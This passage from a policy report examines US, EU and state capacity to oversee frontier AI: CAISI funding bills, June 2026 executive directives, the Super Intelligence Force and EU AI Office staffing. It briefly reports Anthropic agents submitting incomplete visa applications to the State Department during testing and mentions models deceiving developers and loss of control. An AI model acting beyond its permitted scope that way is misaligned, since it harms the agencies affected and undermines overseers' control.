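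Members also withdrew two related amendments. Obernolte's would have lifted the bill's cap of 15 on technical experts the centre could hire outside the ordinary federal rules. The other, from Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, concerned appropriations and the repayment of loans.

### Why support has not become money

CAISI has support in both parties and in the White House. In April 2026 members of the House wrote to the leaders of the Appropriations Committee asking them to prioritise NIST and its AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). At a hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Lofgren said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. OpenAI has also lobbied for a stronger centre, though it has an interest in dealing with a familiar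 civilian testing body rather than security officials who might delay its products.

None of these people can provide the money alone. If Congress had passed H.R. 9363 with Obernolte's $100 million in it, the bill would have authorised up to that amount for the centre, but the centre would have received no new money until the appropriators acted, and they could still have given it $10 million. The two limits also reinforce each other, because the appropriators' limit holds down the authorisation, and a low authorisation gives the appropriators little reason to provide more.

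Appropriators also have to find the money within a shrinking total. The House bill for fiscal 2027 provides $725 million for NIST's research, excluding members' local projects, which is $119 million less than the year before, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to $100 million within that sum would take about an eighth of it from NIST's other work, including research on cyber security and quantum computing, which members who support CAISI may value just as much.

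The president's request has the same difficulty. It would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, more than H.R. 9363 would authorise. It would also cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. If that total includes CAISI's money, funding for the other laboratory programmes would fall by about 16%. Congress has resisted deep cuts to NIST before, and it could protect the other laboratories partly at the centre's expense.

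When lawmakers cannot agree on a spending bill in time, they usually pass a stopgap law that keeps funding programmes at roughly the previous year's rate. A programme can therefore receive the same sum as last year even if a majority wants to double it, because lawmakers are disputing something else in the bill.

### The bill and the budget after the elections

The American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's approval on 25 June as the latest action on H.R. 9363. The bill still needs to pass the full House and the Senate.

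Several other bills could carry the same provisions. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February, has a subtitle on CAISI, and the House's American Leadership in AI Act has a similar section. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST, but it lost most Democrats' support because it would limit state AI laws. The number of bills shows broad interest in CAISI, but it also means that CAISI's supporters have more texts to negotiate over.

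Congress had also not finished the fiscal 2027 appropriation as of the latest drafts. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in May by 32 votes to 28, whereas the Science Committee's vote on H.R. 9363 was unanimous. The House version provides $77.3 billion for commerce, justice and science, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The Senate's text was still a draft for committee use on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.1 billion and supports NIST research in AI and other fields. The extra $3.7 billion or so might leave money for CAISI, but the same bill also funds many larger agencies.

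The Senate Appropriations Committee has also published the text of a stopgap funding bill, the *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027*. A normal stopgap would keep the centre at about $10 million plus what remains of the loan.

The November elections changed the politics of authorisation more than the immediate budget. Unless Congress passes H.R. 9363 in the last weeks of the year, the bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and a sponsor will need to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the committees in the new Congress, so Lofgren or another Democrat could bring back the $100 million figure, and new leaders of the Appropriations Committee could raise the $20 million ceiling. Obernolte's support would still help, because Trump can veto whatever Congress passes.

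If the fiscal 2027 budget slips past January, Democrats will have more say over it, but most of the year's spending will already have occurred at the old rate. An appropriation near $100 million therefore looks very unlikely before fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. A sum between $10 million and the president's $28 million seems more likely this year.

Congress could also require the centre, in return for funding, to publish its assessments, or at least to explain to committees why it has withheld one. A new majority could do this more easily than it could choose the centre's director, because the centre would remain part of the executive branch even if Congress funded it generously.

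### Moving closer to the White House

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. In November AP, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, said that officials at the centre were now reporting informally to a White House office.

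Part of this arrangement changed in November, when Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, temporarily took over the national cyber director's office. If the reporting line is still in place, the centre's staff now answer partly to him.

On a more hopeful reading, the centre will gain influence and perhaps money. AP attributes this view to unnamed people who think closeness to Trump could raise its profile. The White House official who spoke to The Information similarly said that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. They have a point, since nobody had to listen to CAISI when it sat several levels down in the Commerce Department, and UK AISI has gained a good deal from its ties to the prime minister.

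Others, cited by AP, worry that the White House could compromise the center's independence by changing or playing down its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, said nonpartisan or bipartisan experts are valuable in such institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, objected that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, which pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions in public.

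The record since April is short, but it supports the critics. If Lutnick did invite the White House to get involved then, its involvement coincided with the removal of one director, the withdrawal of the May announcement and the end of public reports. It did not give the centre much say over Anthropic's models or OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Transformer found that the centre was only marginally involved in GPT-5.6's release. The promised money has not arrived either. The president requested $28 million before the plan to move the three officials, so the move cannot explain the request.

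British experience suggests that a government institute can be both influential and open. UK AISI works closely with ministers and still publishes research, including results that embarrass developers. The American centre could do both if its staff briefed the White House while NIST kept control of its methods and publications. H.R. 9363 comes close to this design by keeping the centre inside NIST and giving its director direct access to the president's advisers. But the bill would let the director decide what to publish, and the administration appoints the director and has already shown that it can remove a director in four days.

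## The White House and the US security agencies

In June 2026 President Trump signed two directives that gave most of the government's new work on frontier AI to security agencies. Neither directive names CAISI, the civilian testing centre. There is little public evidence that the security agencies have gained staff or money for this work.

### The June executive order

Trump signed the first directive, an executive order, on 2 June, after a postponement in May (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The delay seems to have changed little, since the final text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026).

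Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, while CISA defends civilian government networks. The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials help select.

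The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the head of NIST, and is not among the bodies the order directs the NSA director to consult about the threshold. A Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times called the order a win for Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Some other officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

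The Treasury Department also has to run a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse works with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for flaws, verify them and decide which ones need patches first. This work could prevent a good deal of damage, but it covers the software that AI might attack, not the AI models.

The 60-day deadline for the access framework fell on 1 August. A few days later the White House met AI companies to discuss safety, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that both sides kept the talks private. By September officials expected early access to new models, as their reported request to withhold them from UK AISI shows. However, the 30-day period is tied to a planned release, so it would not have covered the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

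### The national security memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Its 15 addressees do not include the commerce secretary.

Most of the memorandum is about the government's own use of AI. It directs agencies to make frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Most of the testing it requires covers systems that agencies use themselves. An intelligence agency needs to know whether its own AI tools are reliable, but that is a separate question from whether a commercial model could help someone build a weapon.

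A few provisions could still add to oversight capacity. The NSA and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Agencies also have to plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range, and start building a reserve of outside experts. The NSA's existing AI Security Center has to work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence director to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships are meant mainly to prevent the theft of American models. They allow the government to share intelligence on threats, help vet employees and run joint exercises in which testers attack the companies' systems.

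The memorandum replaced one that President Biden issued in 2024, which gave civilian testers a larger role. According to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*, Biden's version made the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the companies' official point of contact and directed it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. It also required the Energy Department to develop quick tests for nuclear and radiological threats from AI models. In the public text of Trump's memorandum, the department's main task is to develop AI for national security missions through its Genesis Mission. The earlier testing work may continue under other authority, or under the classified annex that was due in early September.

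| Body | Order of 2 June | Memorandum of 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Sets the threshold for covered models and helps to design the test | Helps companies protect their models and drafts test methods |
| Treasury | Runs the clearinghouse and helps to design the test | Contributes to a strategy on AI risk |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on the test, the threshold and the clearinghouse | Reviews the risk strategy and test methods |
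| Director of national intelligence | No named role | Studies foreign AI and drafts test methods |
| Energy Department | No named role | Develops AI for security missions and helps to plan computing |
| Commerce Department | Advises on the test and the access framework | No named role |

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) read the two directives together as a turn to a more cautious, custodial stance. That describes the order fairly well but the memorandum less well, since an agency told to adopt new models without delay has a reason to want them released.

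### The restriction of Mythos and Fable

In early summer 2026 the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and later relented. The episode helps show who has influence, because the government used legal power over a model that its own testers had apparently just examined.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer cites a Politico list of the seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them worked at CAISI. The list consists of Cairncross, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, and three White House aides. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

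Pressure to reopen access also came from senior officials. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pushed Commerce to work with Anthropic. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pressed for lighter demands on industry, in line with the views of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's first AI czar. Trump also listened to several business leaders.

Outsiders cannot know how much the test results mattered in private. Someone may have summarised them for Bessent or Wiles, and accounts of White House arguments usually come from people who took a side. But if the results had been the main reason for the decision, Fall would probably have been in the first discussions. The case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the administration delayed and then approved, was similar.

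The June order would not necessarily have changed the outcome. If its process had been running, the NSA could have tested the model's hacking ability and found that it met the threshold. That finding would not have required anyone to restrict the model, and the same group of advisers would still have made the choice. The NSA's director may be taken more seriously than the head of a small Commerce office, but the order does not guarantee it.

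The episode also shows the limits of the order's promise not to create a licensing system. Under the relevant clause, nothing in that section authorises one. But the clause does not affect export control law, which the administration used to do much of what a licensing authority could do, without the published criteria such an authority would have.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a corporate lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Its members include Vice President JD Vance, Bessent and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, and Sacks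 takes part from outside government.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the group chose to work on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". In its account of the meeting, reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House also promised a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

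The Force has 120 days to report to the president. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or on 12 February if it began with the first meeting. According to the Hindustan Times, it will cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. After the report, Trump can extend the Force's work or hand its functions to an agency. Handing them to an agency would matter more for capacity, because an agency can have its own budget and permanent posts.

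No public account mentions the Force having its own staff or budget. It may have a small secretariat that hasn't been reported, since the White House has released few details and most public information about the charter comes from the Wall Street Journal. The known plans suggest the Force will borrow most of what it needs. Its charter relies on existing legal powers, and the Force has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to evaluate the risks. Sacks, who co-chairs that council, has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models.

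Clayton has described the Force's purpose in different ways. He told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and officials told the paper that the group would treat industry as mainly responsible for managing risk. Two weeks later he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, and he cited this as a reason to consider mandatory incident reporting.

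Compulsory reporting would strengthen the government's legal authority, since federal officials now depend largely on companies to tell them what has gone wrong, but it would probably require legislation from Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

### The accord and the Justice Department

The Force's work builds on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on 29 September. They promised stronger internal controls and safety assessments by outside auditors, and their executives agreed to meet regularly to set best practices. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reported that he also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

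The accord could save officials some work if the auditors are competent and share their findings with the government. But the government would still need people who can tell a thorough audit from a weak one. The accord also sets no legal penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. Clayton has said the government must make sure the companies act on their commitments.

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Two senior department officials lead it, and the FBI and several of the department's divisions each send a representative. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the task force's six functions from the memo. They include organising AI cases, sorting out overlapping investigations and writing guidance for prosecutors, and none involves testing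 models.

The Justice Department's new task force took over the staff and open cases of an AI task force that the department had announced in January, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force may help prosecutors punish fraudsters and foreign hackers who misuse AI. It could also put some pressure on developers, because one of its leaders, Stephen Weiss, said the department would press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave.

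### Why security capacity is hard to forecast

Most of the evidence a forecaster would want is secret. The government publishes its total intelligence budget but not what the NSA spends on testing AI models. The test under the June order is classified, and so is the annex to the memorandum. The public might not know whether the NSA has hired 50 model testers since June or none.

The public documents show that the directives provided no money. Both depend on the "availability of appropriations", so agencies must pay for the new work from existing budgets or ask Congress for more. The memorandum attaches the same condition to the AI test range.

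Staff on loan make the government's experts harder to count. Suppose CAISI has about 30 people and three of them move to the White House, as the administration reportedly planned in October. The White House gains three experts and CAISI loses a tenth of its staff, but the government's total doesn't change. A careless count could also include evaluators from other agencies twice if they take part in CAISI's tests.

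New coordinating bodies can make oversight capacity appear to grow when it hasn't. Between June and November the administration created or ordered a clearinghouse, an access framework, the Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department task force. Each one needs meetings, and the people best able to brief them on a dangerous model are often the people who would otherwise be testing it. Coordination still has some value, since an established process might have brought the testers in earlier in the Mythos case.

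An agency with more AI duties may not have more people. In 2025 the NSA and the CIA offered some employees voluntary resignation, and the CIA planned to dismiss some recent hires, according to The Independent's *New task force to review US intelligence agencies* (2025). Those cuts were not aimed at AI specialists, and an agency can shrink overall while it hires in one field.

### Are security agencies the right home?

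The security agencies have several advantages over CAISI. The memorandum tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical staff, while the House bill would let CAISI use similar powers for at most 15 experts. The security agencies also already employ many people with security clearances. In ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Brad Carson, the president of the group, which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the memorandum's focus on technical talent, secure computing and testing facilities.

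Classified expertise may be the security agencies' most important advantage. A tester who finds that a model can break into a network needs to know whether foreign spies can already do the same, and the NSA is well placed to answer. In the nuclear field, a tester without a security clearance might not be able to tell whether a model's answer was dangerous or merely wrong. These are good reasons for security agencies to do part of the testing, and CAISI's agreements with developers already allow tests in classified settings.

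The main drawback is secrecy. Outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a test they cannot see, so they can give Congress less help in judging the quality of the work. The agencies also want to use the models they would be examining. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticized the memorandum for supporting civil liberties only in words while speeding up deployment. EPIC, a privacy group, was writing about the government's own use of AI, but an agency eager to deploy a model may also be slow to report reasons for delaying it.

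Security agencies may also take a narrow view of risk. The June order measures models only on their cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, even if it gave expert help with a pathogen or was good at deceiving its developers. The Force's three areas are broader, and one of them, "model control and accountability", could include the loss of human control over AI systems. Bessent, who sits on the Force and whose department helps design the cyber test, has called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

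## The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but fewer staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and penalise developers who break the EU's 2024 AI Act. In July it had 145 staff, 72 of them in the two units that do most of this enforcement.

### What the AI Act allows

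The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the office could only ask developers to cooperate. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including biological attacks, cyber attacks and loss of human control. They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026).

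*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office can use in sequence, backed by fines. The table pairs each with the staff it seems to need, judging by the posts in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).

| Power | What the office can do | Staff it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, training data summaries and safety reports | Lawyers to draft requests, specialists to judge the answers, operations staff to track deadlines |
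| Evaluations (Article 92) | Test a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary | Model testers, security researchers, experts in biological and other risks |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Risk specialists, and lawyers who can defend the decision |
| Fines (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Investigators, lawyers, paralegals to manage the evidence |

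The match is approximate, because the Commission wants technical, legal and policy staff to work on cases together. Still, it shows why the office can't hire only AI researchers. The Commission wants lawyers with at least two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on work such as audits or investigations. Operations specialists would sort messages from developers and flag missed deadlines, since requests for information achieve little if late answers go unnoticed.

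The office can evaluate a model if the developer provides insufficient information or if the office's scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the detailed rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must grant access and how the Commission selects independent experts. The rules also cover a developer's access to the case file and its written reply to preliminary findings, so any case that might end in a fine will take lawyers some time.

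Legal commentators disagree about the maximum fine for a developer that ignores a request for information or denies access to a model. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover and Mondaq at 3%. Mondaq is probably right, because it traces the 1% limit to a different article, which covers AI systems rather than general-purpose models. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

The power to take a model off the European market, like a British testing law, is weaker against a company that isn't selling the model there. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, access to Claude Mythos Preview, before the Commission had the power to compel the company to share anything.

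### How many people work there

A Commission official gave Soares the July figures. The official counted 38 people in the AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models, and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit. The rest of the 145 work in four other teams, partly on industrial policy.

Press counts differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the safety unit, while the Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico, gives 37. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives 71 for the two units together. One or two arrivals or departures could explain these small differences. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave a higher figure in a reply to the European Parliament, saying the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández,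 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Her reply became public in June, but the unit did not necessarily shrink between June and July, since her count and the press counts may have treated temporary staff or trainees differently.

Which units are counted affects the headcount more than these small differences do. Headlines about a team of 36 leave out the lawyers and compliance staff who work outside that team, while the figure of 145 includes many people who will never work on an enforcement case, so 72 is the better number for most purposes.

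The office has grown since it opened in 2024, though more slowly than it planned. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds that year. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and said it would recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to at least 160 if nobody left, but seven months after the deadline it had 145.

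### A slow start in hiring

The office was slow to fill its most important technical posts. The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that more than 100 days after starting work, the office had neither a head of the safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The think tank contrasted this with UK AISI, which in less than three months had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier AI companies.

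The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole office, ran it as well. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy and mobile roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. An experienced official may be a reasonable choice for a unit that has to get decisions through the Commission, if he has strong technical people around him. The Commission took even longer to appoint a scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, but it did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until summer 2026.

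The office did attract some good specialists below that level. Its safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. But some people left. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined in early 2025 and had left by July 2026. At least two people moved from the office to UK AISI in 2025.

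Fixed EU salary grades make it harder for the office to recruit, and so does its hiring procedure. Applicants for the contract posts advertised in July 2026 had to register in the EU's recruitment database and send the office a separate expression of interest by 8 September. When a vacancy arises, officials search the applications for the best matches and may require those candidates to take a computer-based test, attend an interview, or both. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

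The office can also hire only EU citizens, whereas UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, also described pressure to balance nationalities, though he doubted that any formal rule requires it. The AI Office would find it hard to change the citizenship and testing rules because they apply across the Commission.

The office is trying to hire faster. In 2026 its compliance unit advertised for an administrative assistant whose main tasks might include helping to organise the recruitment of enforcement staff (European Commission (2026)).

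### The 38 additional posts

Just before enforcement began, AP reported that the EU was "now expanding its AI Office with an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. The report was premature because the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

The July job advertisement is almost certainly for the same posts. It gives an estimate of about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027, all to enforce the AI Act. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

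Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported an earlier plan to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems. The 38 posts may be what remained of that plan, or the part of it that needed new money. Adding the two figures together, or adding either to the 35 recruits that the office promised for 2025, could therefore count the same posts twice.

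The 2027 budget is now law, but its published totals do not show whether the AI Office got the posts. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026) reports that negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on €199.7 billion in spending commitments on 11 November. The Parliament gave final approval on 25 November by 406 votes to 184, with 69 abstentions (Votemap's *Final vote on the EU budget for 2027*). The office advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. At those rates, 38 people would cost between $2 million and $5 million a year before overheads, which is too little to identify in the budget's totals. The Commission does not appear to have confirmed the posts publicly.

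During negotiations in September, the member states accepted the Commission's own administrative budget almost unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026). This is mildly encouraging, because they could have cut it. However, they said they expected stable staffing levels across the EU institutions, so the Commission may have to find some of the posts by shrinking other teams. They also wanted to take €55 million from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for digital projects, though that need not affect salaries.

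The office will therefore probably get most of the 38 posts, but a forecast should not count them as staff yet. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have 110 people, about 50% more than in July 2026. The office has hired slowly so far, so many of the new staff may not start until late 2027.

### The call for 160 staff

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts want the enforcement staff to grow much faster. In an open letter, they asked the Commission to raise the number from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The target probably comes from an earlier report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models.

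The target counts only the people who supervise these models, while the office's 145 employees include other staff. To meet it, the safety unit would have to grow more than fourfold, or by about 30 people a year for four years. The entire office grew by no more than 20 people in the roughly ten months to July 2026. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has asked for even more, at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units, nearly three times their present size.

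Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that money alone would not be enough and that the Commission also had to offer competitive pay and secure contracts. He seems right, because if the EU granted 120 posts on one-year contracts, the office might struggle to fill them with people who could test a frontier model.

### The first requests for information

The office used its new powers within a month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm deals with the office for developers and 29 August was a Saturday. Some companies may also have received their requests later than others.

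In one set of requests, the Commission asked about the safety and security of models, including whether outsiders had evaluated them and how developers monitored them after release. It did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The Commission asked them for those summaries and for details of how they complied with copyright law.

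The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. A company may decline to answer a "simple" request when the office is investigating certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that also built the underlying model. Requests about the models themselves fall under a different article, and Mondaq describes them as legally binding.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any formal evaluation, corrective measure or fine under these powers by early December. This is only weak evidence of timidity. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission teams that enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Those teams had more staff and opened cases against X and others within months of the rules taking effect, but they imposed no fines in the first year.

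The office also prefers to settle problems through discussion. It calls its technical talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the talks were achieving anything, since a developer might strengthen a safeguard after one without the public hearing of it.

### Can a small team enforce the rules?

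Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter oversight, argued in Soares' article that the office should focus its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models. The Act reduces the office's workload by making developers assess their own risks, so that the office mainly checks their work. Most leading developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules, but Meta has refused. The Commission has said it will send more requests to companies that have not signed than to those that have.

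If the safety unit focused on eight developers and kept six of its 38 people for management and general work, it would have roughly four people for each developer. That is one for each of the main risks the Commission has identified: chemical, biological and nuclear attacks; cyber attacks; loss of control; and mass manipulation. Those four would have to follow every new model the company developed. If half of the 38 proposed posts went to the safety unit, each developer would have about six. Four to six people could read a company's safety documents closely and ask good questions, but they could hardly also run their own tests across all four risks. By comparison, UK AISI, which had no law to enforce, had about 90 technical staff in August 2025.

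Outside contractors could do some of the testing. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate AI agents. But Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and some of them also work for the companies that build them. METR and Redwood Research, for example, studied the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. Stricter screening for conflicts of interest would leave the Commission with fewer evaluators to choose from.

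The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. It held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its members can warn the office about a risk, and the office can appoint them to carry out an evaluation. This gives the office expertise that it could not easily recruit. But the panel is an advisory body, not a permanent testing team, and it also supports national regulators. If each member gave the office one day a week, which may be optimistic, the panel would provide as much working time as 12 full-time staff.

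The office also has difficulty concentrating on the most capable models because it does not choose all of its work. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. It supervises AI systems whose developers also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines. Since 2 December it has shared responsibility for a new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. The ban is worthwhile, but enforcing it may take lawyers and technical staff away from the most capable models.

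AI Founders expects a team this small to act selectively, mostly after complaints. The August requests, which the office sent to more than 30 companies on its own initiative, suggest that it can do somewhat better. But a letter asking for a missing document is about the least demanding use of its powers. A contested case against a large developer would need model testers, investigators and lawyers for months, and the office could probably handle only one or two at a time while still supervising the other companies.

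Such a case would also need political support. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. More staff would help the office prove that a developer had broken the rules, but they would not make that threat easier for the Commission's leaders to ignore.

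## US states and private auditors

From 2028, Illinois will make every large AI developer hire an outside auditor each year. The developer pays for the audit, so the state needs only enough staff to supervise the auditors. New York and California have also passed laws on frontier AI, but neither requires outside audits.

The three laws cover mostly the same companies. Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because the developers offer their models in all three states.

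### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

The audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* start on 1 January 2028. Developers must give their auditors all the material they reasonably need, including full versions of documents that the public sees only in part. However, a developer can forbid auditors from taking notes and require them to do all their reading on its premises. The auditors report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and assess its "internal controls". The act does not define this term, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, so the first auditors will have some freedom to decide how closely to examine these controls.

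The audit checks whether a developer has published a framework and followed it, not whether its models are safe. Developers write their own frameworks, including the thresholds for treating a capability as dangerous, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass. Auditors don't have to test any models. Still, Cooley (2026) calls the audits a significant change from self-reported compliance, and that seems right. If a company promised to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, then skipped the test to meet a launch date, a competent auditor should notice.

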